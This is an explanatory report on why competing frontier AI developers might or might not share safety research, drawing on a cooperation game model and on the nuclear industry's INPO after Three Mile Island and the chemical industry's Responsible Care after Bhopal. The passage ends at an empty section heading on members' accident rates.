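# Cooperation on safety research among competing AI developers

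## Why competitors might share safety research, and why they might not

Companies that compete to build and sell AI systems can share research on preventing those systems from doing harm. Cooperation matters most among frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. One argument for sharing is that a serious failure at one developer may lead all of them to lose customers and public trust and to face new regulation. But being first is an advantage, and a developer that helps a rival, or takes time for precautions that the rival skips, may lose its lead. Chemical makers and the operators of American nuclear power plants faced the same considerations long ago and set up bodies to regulate their own members, with unequal success.

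### The terms

Safety research is work on finding, measuring and preventing harmful behaviour or misuse of a product, such as testing whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a poison. It is distinct from work that makes the product more capable, such as teaching the chatbot more chemistry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. It also gives examples of results that developers would share widely out of self-interest. However, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures also advance capabilities, so a developer that gives away a safety method may also give away part of its product.

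A public good benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published test for dangerous behaviour is an example, since any developer can run it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, are also public goods, and concludes that private firms will produce too few of them. An unpublished safety technique is what economists call a club good, because its owner can keep others from using it even though their use would leave no less for the owner. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks as another example. Safety research therefore becomes a public good only when its owner publishes it.

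A developer free rides when it benefits from others' safety work without contributing any, for example by running a rival's published tests and funding none of its own. The firm that does the work pays for all of it but gets only a fraction of the benefit. If every firm waits for the others, little safety research gets done.

One firm's failure can hurt or help its rivals, an effect called a spillover. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the American chemical industry, mentions that news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including uncontaminated ones. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example of a rival benefiting, in which bad news at the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its competitor AMD.

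Firms share a reputation when the public, investors or regulators judge a whole industry by one firm's failure. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that the public held the spill against his firm too. Barnett and King argue that this happens because outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. They add that one firm's failure can also cost its rivals money without harming their reputations. The United States government, for example, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up the country's toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had filled them.

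A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit a firm gets from being first to develop or sell a product. For instance, customers may have built their own software around the product and would find switching expensive.

An event study measures how far share prices departed from their expected path after an event. If a firm's shares fall by 4 percent on a day when the wider market's movement implied a fall of 1 percent, the event cost its owners about 3 percent. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the method, which assumes that a rational market prices news at once. Applied to the rivals of the firm that failed, the method shows whether they gained or lost value overall. It shows only this net effect, which may combine losses from reduced trust with gains from capturing customers. The estimate will also be wrong if the index used to represent the market contains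 a rival that profited from the accident.

### Five kinds of cooperation

Competitors can cooperate on safety in ways that cost them very different amounts.

| What competitors do | What each firm gives up |
|---|---|
| Publish results | Exclusive use of a finding |
| Report threats and incidents to rivals | Knowledge of its own weak points and embarrassments |
| Test each other's products | Control over who looks for faults, and over what they find |
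| Agree common standards | Freedom to choose its own level of care |
| Slow down together | Time, revenue and perhaps the lead itself |

This order usually holds, but exceptions are easy to find. Publishing a method that also makes models more capable may put a firm at a greater disadvantage than a mild common standard would. Publishing is the only one of these steps a firm can take alone. Testing requires one willing rival, and slowing down requires nearly all of them, since a firm that slows down by itself lets its rivals get ahead.

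Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists most of these forms and adds pooling computing power for safety tests and jointly building models to test on. He distinguishes direct cooperation between developers from cooperation through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. He thinks direct cooperation can go deeper because firms can exchange technical expertise hands-on and make binding commitments to each other. He worries that fear of antitrust law will deter firms from cooperating even where it would plainly do good.

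### The argument from collective action

Much of the later discussion goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI. The paper begins with the ordinary reasons firms make safe products. Customers pay more for them, courts make firms pay damages for dangerous products, and regulators ban the most dangerous ones. The paper argues that all three incentives work less well for AI.

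Customers can punish a developer for a dangerous product only if they recognise the danger, and hardly anyone outside the developer can judge the safety of a complex neural network. The developer may not be able to judge it either. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor substitute for judging safety in advance when a failure might be catastrophic.

Liability is hard to apply to many of the harms because they fall on people who never bought the product, or are spread so thinly that no court could assign them to one firm, as with a general loss of trust in what people read online. Courts also cannot collect more than a firm has, so the firm has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse.

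Regulation requires technical knowledge that regulators often lack, it moves slowly, and companies can relocate to escape it. In 2019, very little regulation was aimed at AI either. That last point is now dated. Felstead notes that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluation, mitigation and reporting from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The rest of the argument is less dated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds that companies may have too little incentive to reduce harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

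Competition makes weak incentives for safety even weaker. Suppose that several firms are building similar systems and each wants to be first. One cuts its spending on safety to go faster. This hurts the others' prospects, so they cut too. The firms end up in roughly the same competitive positions as if none had cut, but all their products are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because all the firms would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Drug companies also profit from speed but do not behave this way, which Askell and colleagues attribute to regulation, liability and customers having together raised the minimum level of safety. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while still competing over everything else.

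To find out what favours it they use a simple game with two firms, each of which either cooperates or defects. Let *p* be the probability, in the first firm's estimate, that the second will cooperate. Write *a* for the first firm's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is rational for the first firm when

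*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Each of the five factors changes one term. The everyday examples come mostly from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper.

- High trust raises *p*. Firms can earn it by disclosing what they spend on safety and by committing themselves in public.
- Shared upside raises *a*, the value of cooperating together. Companies that meet to compare methods against fraud do so because all of them gain.
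- Low exposure raises *b*, so that being the only honest party hurts less. When the European Union made lead-free solder a condition of selling electronics there, a manufacturer who complied had little to fear from one who did not.
- Low advantage reduces *c*, the reward for cheating. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs would no longer fit.
- Shared downside reduces *d*. If failures hurt the whole industry, a world in which everyone skimps becomes worse for everyone.

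Rearranging the inequality gives *p* × (*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*) × (*d* − *b*), which shows when trust alone can make cooperation the better choice. Enough trust will always do so if mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than cheating a cooperative partner (*a* > *c*). If cheating has the higher payoff, and cooperating alone is worse than joint neglect (*b* < *d*), no amount of trust is enough and cooperation requires changing the payoffs.

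Shared reputation matters in this scheme mainly through the last factor. It makes joint neglect of safety damaging for the firms, but it does much less to deter a free rider, which expects all its rivals to be careful and would like to be the one exception.

The paper acknowledges that its game leaves out some features of real cooperation. Cooperation comes in degrees, firms may skimp on safety without meaning to, and a firm often cannot tell whether its rival has kept its word. Repeated interaction encourages cooperation because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress in AI would weaken this incentive somewhat, because a race that ends quickly resembles a game played once.

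They propose four strategies. The first is to correct false beliefs, especially that the risks are negligible or that the firms' interests conflict more than they do. The second is to collaborate on research problems with widely useful solutions, such as methods for verifying what a system can do, common benchmarks and shared datasets. The third is to open more of the development process to outside scrutiny, preferably step by step, so that nobody has to trust too much at once. The fourth is to reward high standards and penalise low ones through public praise and blame, money, law, or industry-specific favours such as early access to new computing hardware. They deduce these strategies from the five factors and have not tested them. The second strategy bears most directly on shared research, but they acknowledge that ideas, data and code are hard to separate from a company's product plans.

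The whole argument also depends on a first-mover advantage in AI, because a firm has reason to sacrifice safety for speed only if speed brings a lasting reward. Askell and colleagues do not defend this assumption, and they acknowledge that the advantage may not exist. The first firm can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers, but later firms can learn from its research without paying for it, know more about what the market wants, and face more settled rules. Some of the literature that Askell and colleagues cite finds that later firms often do better. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the advantage is at least moderate. If the advantage is weak, firms have less reason to skimp on safety and less to lose by sharing research.

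Competition does not always discourage safety. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a risky release can damage a company's reputation, which may give the company more reason to be cautious than short-term pressure suggests. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which competing firms that build products on a language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value its spending creates.

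### When sharing pays

A small sum shows what the decision turns on. Its figures are an illustration made for this text and describe no real company.

Firm A has a safety technique that its rival, firm B, lacks. A serious failure at B would cost B 1,000. It would also cost A 30 percent of that, or 300, because the two firms share a reputation. Sharing the technique would cost A 1 and cut B's chance of failing by 2 percentage points. A would save 0.02 × 300 = 6 on average, so it gains by sharing. It would still gain as long as a failure at B cost A more than 5 percent of B's loss. At 5 percent, A's average saving would equal the cost of sharing.

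Now suppose that B's customers would instead switch to A, bringing it a gain of 100. By making B safer, A forgoes an expected gain of 0.02 × 100 = 2. It also bears the cost of 1 for sharing, so it ends up 3 worse off, even though the technique is the same. Sharing could also leave A worse off in a race for first place, if the technique made B faster as well as safer.

B saves 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 in both versions. So even when A loses 3 by sharing, the two firms together gain 17, and both would be better off if B paid A any price between 3 and 20. Such a sale is hard to arrange, because B cannot easily judge the technique before seeing it and has no need to buy it afterwards.

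The same figures show why some research never happens. Suppose the technique doesn't exist yet and would cost 22 to develop. It is worth 20 to B and 6 to A, so neither will pay for it alone, even though its combined value of 26 is more than the cost.

A company's incentive to share safety research depends on whether a rival's failure would hurt or help it, and by how much. Barnett and King cite some older evidence. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, a portfolio of 50 rival stocks fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after a poisoner tampered with the painkiller Tylenol. These losses are substantial, but Barnett and King chose the examples to support the hypothesis that failures harm rivals, and cases in which rivals profited would not have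 supported it.

There is little evidence on how an AI incident at one company affects its rivals. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the value of the company concerned, but this doesn't show how rivals were affected. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04 percent at the firms that had the incidents and a loss of 0.13 percent over three days across the financial industry. The sample was only five firms, and they were users of AI, whose reputations may not rise and fall with those of frontier developers.

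Even when one firm's failure does great harm to its rivals, each rival may still wait for somebody else to prevent the next one. If rivals do set up a joint body, it may benefit them more than the public. Barnett and King report that, for several such bodies, researchers found a benefit to firms in the industry but no evidence that members had curbed their harmful practices. Three questions therefore apply to nuclear power, chemicals, aviation, autonomous vehicles and frontier AI: whether the failure hurt rivals, whether they cooperated, and whether safety improved.

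## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation got out. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had at first made the same mistake, but no warning had reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

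The accident almost ruined General Public Utilities, which owned the plant. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* recounts that the company cut its dividend and told shareholders on 9 May that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs. Companies not involved in the accident suffered too. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) mentions stricter safety rules and the cancellation of several planned reactors.

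### Why the utilities acted together

After the accident, one of the committees formed by the electric utilities recommended an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a lasting answer to the problems of running plants, according to a National Academies volume. Executives of two utilities, Duke Power and the Salt River Project, led the committee that set it up. No law required the utilities to create INPO. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says they incorporated it in 1979, before the presidential commission on the accident had published its final report.

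In the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) drew on well over one hundred interviews and judged safety practices before the accident appalling. His title describes how the executives came to see their position. The public did not distinguish between one company's reactors and another's, so the executives feared that a second accident at any plant would turn the country against all of them. Even a careful utility could therefore lose its reactors because another company was careless.

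*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an example of how seriously nuclear utilities took their shared reputation. General Public Utilities sued the manufacturer of its reactor, and evidence began to come out that embarrassed both companies. Other nuclear utilities pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. The utilities' shared reputation gave them a reason to improve safety, but also a reason to keep bad news from the public.

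Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, emphasizes money. Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensation for nuclear accidents, had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant once the damage exceeded the first layer of insurance. Devanney says the utilities realized only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other. But the rule had by then been in force for about four years without leading them to police each other, and Trout cites this as a reason to doubt that shared liability is enough. Companies pay their share only after an accident and can easily ignore it until then.

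Later events showed that the executives' fear was reasonable. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident, and Germany gave up nuclear power.

### How INPO works

INPO sends teams of experienced operators, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant. They look at how the staff run and maintain the reactor, how the company trains them, and how its managers respond to problems. Inspectors from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly check whether a plant obeys the rules. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

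The inspectors then give the utility a report, with recommendations and an overall grade. INPO keeps these from the public, but it shows every plant's grade to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who know that his plant endangers theirs. Secrecy makes it easier for a plant's staff to speak openly to the inspectors, but it also means that people who live near a plant cannot find out how the industry rated it.

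Between inspections, INPO collects reports of faults and near-accidents, works out their causes and sends the lessons to all its members. This is the part of its work closest to shared safety research. It addresses the failure that preceded Three Mile Island, when a lesson learned by one crew did not reach another that needed it. INPO also exchanges operating data with plants abroad through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

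Utilities also face financial pressure through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that they founded after the accident. A utility must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and according to Trout, INPO's inspection results affect the premiums. A company that skimps on maintenance can therefore expect higher premiums every year, even if it never has an accident. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

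The NRC backs all this with its power to revoke a plant's licence. It has also left much of the oversight of training to INPO. Trout reports Neil Gunningham and Rees's argument that self-regulation lasts only while the industry believes the government would otherwise regulate it more heavily.

These arrangements deal with free riding, which shared reputation alone does little to deter. Inspections make it likely that other companies will find out when one of them skimps on safety, and that company then faces a lower grade, higher premiums and pressure from the regulator. Responsible Care, the programme that chemical makers adopted after the Bhopal disaster, began without outside inspections or penalties of this kind.

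### Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run and had repeatedly warned the company's managers in private, but they had done little.

INPO then broke with its usual secrecy and passed its unheeded warnings to the company's board of directors and to the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes this as evidence of the trade body's considerable power.

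Peer pressure depends on executives caring what their peers think, and for years the managers at Philadelphia Electric apparently did not care enough. Meanwhile the reactors kept running and the public knew nothing of INPO's concerns. INPO could not close the plant. It got results once it went to people who could dismiss the managers, but by then the regulator had already stopped the company from earning anything from its reactors. The threat of exposure was INPO's strongest means of pressure, but INPO could not use it often without losing the candour on which its inspections depended.

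### What the accident cost other utilities

The accident hurt companies that had not caused it, which supports the view that the utilities were each other's hostages. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) describes a dramatic effect on the shares of General Public Utilities and on returns throughout the electric utility industry.

*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* cites earlier research showing that utilities with more nuclear capacity suffered larger falls in share price. The study itself found that investors punished companies with reactors near cities more than others, along with heavily nuclear companies that were already in trouble with the NRC. This fits only partly with Barnett and King's idea that firms share a reputation because outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless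 ones. Investors could use the regulator's record to tell them apart to some extent. A good record therefore gave a utility some protection from other utilities' failures, which was a reason to take care even without INPO.

These results warrant caution. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* criticises Bowen and colleagues' method of adding up the unexplained part of share returns over a period. Even a correct estimate of the losses would not reveal their cause. Investors may have expected the public to turn against nuclear power, or just new rules that would make reactors more expensive to run. The distinction hardly matters to a utility deciding whether to help its neighbours, because it loses money either way.

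The pattern was also absent after the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in 1986. Shares in American utilities with more nuclear capacity did not fall further than shares in the rest. *A Comparison* calls this an anomaly. Investors may have thought they could learn little about American plants, or about what American regulators would do next, from an accident at a Soviet reactor of a different design. If so, an accident hurts rivals mainly when people believe the same thing could happen at the rivals' plants.

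### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants became more reliable. *Learning by accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied the fall in the risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island. Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, and cites a model built at MIT in 1998 in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

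It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare. The absence of serious accidents is weak evidence, because they are so rare that a few decades without one would not be very surprising even without INPO. Rees, who studied INPO most closely, gives it much of the credit, but interviews with people in the industry are better evidence of how it changed their behaviour than of how much it reduced the risk.

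INPO may also have succeeded partly because its advice saved utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million. A utility therefore had good reason to accept help from its peers in preventing shutdowns, whatever it thought about the reputation of nuclear power.

### Did it work only because utilities did not compete?

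Lessons from INPO may not apply to industries like AI, where companies compete. In 1979 an American utility was usually a regional monopoly, and a state regulator set its prices to cover its costs. It could explain to a utility in the next state how to maintain a pump without losing business, and it would not benefit if that utility had problems. Competing companies might hide what they know and cut spending on safety.

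Deregulation partly tested whether competition makes nuclear plants less safe. From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examined whether they did.

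Hausman used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in safety at the reactors that were sold and subtracts the change over the same period at those that were not. If, hypothetically, emergency shutdowns fell from two a year to one at the sold reactors and from two to one and a half at the others, the method would attribute a fall of half a shutdown a year to the sale and the rest to improvements across the industry. This works only if safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales, so Hausman also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

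The safety record of the sold reactors was, if anything, better than that of the others. They had fewer sudden power changes of the kind that signals a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) acknowledges that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. She points out that safety did not suffer even though the reactors were generating more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found earlier that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total.

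She attributes this to competition, which made breakdowns more expensive for the owner. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so it earns a large profit on almost every hour of operation and loses that profit if an accident closes it for months. A regulated utility had less reason to worry because its prices covered its costs.

The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a short *Comment* (2019). They disagree about whether competition made plants safer, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

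The limits of Hausman's result matter more for AI than for nuclear power. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant, because the owner loses money when the plant is closed. She doubts that the result would hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

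Competition among the nuclear utilities was mild. One company's electricity is the same as another's, and the nuclear plants competed mainly with power stations that burned coal and gas. No owner could take customers from another by bringing out a better reactor a month earlier. In principle a plant gained a little when another went offline, because the market price might rise, yet all the utilities with reactors are still members of INPO. So cooperation on safety can survive ordinary competition between sellers. The utilities never raced to develop a new product, so their experience is not evidence of whether cooperation can survive such a race.

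The companies now trying to build new types of reactor are closer to that situation. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit, partly because INPO's methods were developed around much larger reactors. Others said they might join later, and INPO said it was already talking to most of the leading firms outside the pilot. A former NRC official suggested that newcomers see INPO as more red tape because they have not yet experienced its benefits. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections of existing plants, and Nieh has defended its plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Gunningham and Rees are right that the threat of regulation keeps self-regulation going, fewer inspections could weaken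 that culture.

### INPO as a model for AI

Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear power for lessons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that those who draw on nuclear plant regulation are quite optimistic about adapting it. Trout makes the most detailed use of INPO. He expects a serious AI accident to affect the whole AI industry as Three Mile Island affected nuclear power. He sees the beginnings of a similar body in the Frontier Model Forum, but thinks it has "a very long way to go."

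Trout proposes that the government require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, and encourage them to do so through a mutual like NEIL. The mutual would inspect its members, charge careless ones more, and pay for safety research out of the premiums. This is a clever answer to free riding, since every developer would have to contribute and all would share the results. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the paper.

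Trout admits that the mutual would have little reason to fund speculative research into entirely new kinds of AI system unrelated to its members' existing products. He also acknowledges that critics of this kind of regulation can point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to comply only superficially. Three Mile Island had liability insurance from a different insurer before the accident, which suggests that requiring insurance is not enough by itself. Trout replies that a mutual is better than an ordinary insurer at making companies police each other.

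A harder problem is that inspectors from an AI mutual would have much less to go on than INPO's when telling a developer that it was doing badly. INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like, because many had spent their careers in one and reactors change slowly. By Trout's own account, the methods for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for controlling untrustworthy ones are very new. American AI developers also do not hold an operating licence that a regulator could revoke. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private warnings achieved little until the NRC had closed the plant, and a joint standards body for AI would have no such authority behind it unless a government provided it.

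## Chemical makers after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a plant in Bhopal, India, owned by the American company Union Carbide. Barnett and King put the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000 and call the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others suspected poor training and maintenance.

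Chemical executives in the United States drew much the same conclusion as the nuclear utilities had five years earlier. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, later said that a company could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called Bhopal an issue for the industry, not his company, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

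Cooperation was harder for chemical makers than for the utilities. There were well over a thousand of them, they competed for customers, and no single regulator could shut them all down.

### The trade association's programme

In October 1989, almost five years after Bhopal, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The association had about 180 members, which together produced most of the industry's output. A handful of sulphuric acid producers had founded it in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

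The share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). According to the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In the National Academies volume, Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

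Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The first code, Community Awareness and Emergency Response, required firms to tell people living near a plant about its risks and to respond to their concerns. Firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. The other codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health and safety, transport, and the safety of products once customers had them.

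The codes specified which procedures firms should have, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

No one from outside checked the firms' progress. Each firm assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

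The association was so lenient because antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another for breaking a joint agreement, and because strict enforcement might have driven members away. It relied instead on peer pressure. At regional meetings of chemical executives, the heads of leading firms pressed laggards to do better, but they had little information beyond what the laggards had reported about themselves. INPO also relied partly on peer pressure, but its inspectors had seen the plants for themselves.

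### What one firm's accident cost the others

Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that the shares of other chemical companies fell significantly after Bhopal. The fall was smaller for firms that had written more about environmental matters in their earlier financial reports. Blacconiere and Patten think investors took the fuller disclosure as a sign that a firm was managing its exposure to future regulation. Investors also distinguished between nuclear utilities, but there they relied on a regulator's record rather than on what companies chose to publish.

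Other chemical companies' losses did not last long. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, followed share prices for 20 trading days after the news. Allowing for movements in the wider market, Union Carbide lost about a third of its value at the worst point and was still down 26 percent at the end. Companies that used similar chemicals were down 2.7 percent at worst, and other chemical makers 1.7 percent. Both groups had recovered completely by the end. Kalra and colleagues suggest that investors had marked the shares down out of uncertainty and changed their minds as the facts emerged.

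So investors soon stopped expecting Bhopal itself to cost other chemical makers much. The executives may have worried more about the next accident, now that journalists and the public were watching. Monsanto's director of environmental communication complained in 1985 that even a minor spill had become front-page news.

Barnett and King tested whether later accidents did more harm to rivals. They collected 92 accidents that had killed or injured somebody at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they ran an event study on the shares of other companies with chemical operations over the next five days. Their sample contained 735 companies.

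| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3 percent |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1 percent |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

This is good evidence that the firms shared a reputation and that Bhopal made each of them more vulnerable to the others' mistakes. The pre-Bhopal figure is the weakest, since it is based on only 4 percent of the observations.

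It is harder to show that Responsible Care ended the problem, because much else changed after 1989. For example, people may have begun to forget Bhopal. Barnett and King checked for this by including the time since the disaster in their calculations, and it had no significant effect. They also found that before the programme, an accident at one of the association's members did more harm to the rest of the industry than an accident at a non-member, but afterwards it did not. This comparison is more persuasive than the change over time alone, because fading memories should have reduced the harm from both groups' accidents.

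When a member of Responsible Care had an accident, non-members' shares held up as well as those of other members. The programme was therefore a public good within the industry. Members paid for the plant tours and advertising, and firms that had not joined benefited equally.

The programme survived, although in theory free riding should have destroyed it. King and Lenox suggest that a company like DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it gains by contributing even if others don't. Large firms may also have put pressure on their suppliers, since chemical companies are each other's best customers, though Barnett and King note that the evidence for this is anecdotal.

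### Whether members polluted less

A firm can also free ride after it has joined. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two ways this happens. Careless firms may be especially keen to join because membership improves their image (adverse selection), and members may then do little of what they promised (moral hazard). Lenox had worked on adverse selection with Nash the year before.

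King and Lenox looked for both. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants have had to report their emissions since 1987, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, and classed it as dirty if it emitted more and clean if it emitted less.

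Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. So were firms that were large, well known or heavily dependent on chemicals, which fits the idea that those with the most at stake in the industry's reputation would join. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would explain some of the difference.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox speculate that the programme drew attention to the firms outside it, which then had to work harder. In an interview with the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

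Responsible Care may not have caused its members' slower improvement. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

The programme's effect is hard to measure because firms chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, they would have improved slowly even if the programme was useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation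 Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but the pressure would not itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample, reported no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the calculation.

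Nothing in the codes encouraged firms to pollute, but King and Lenox suggest that the increase may have occurred because membership worked like insurance. A firm that came under criticism could point to Responsible Care as proof that it followed accepted practice. With less to fear from critics, it had less reason to spend money on becoming cleaner.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

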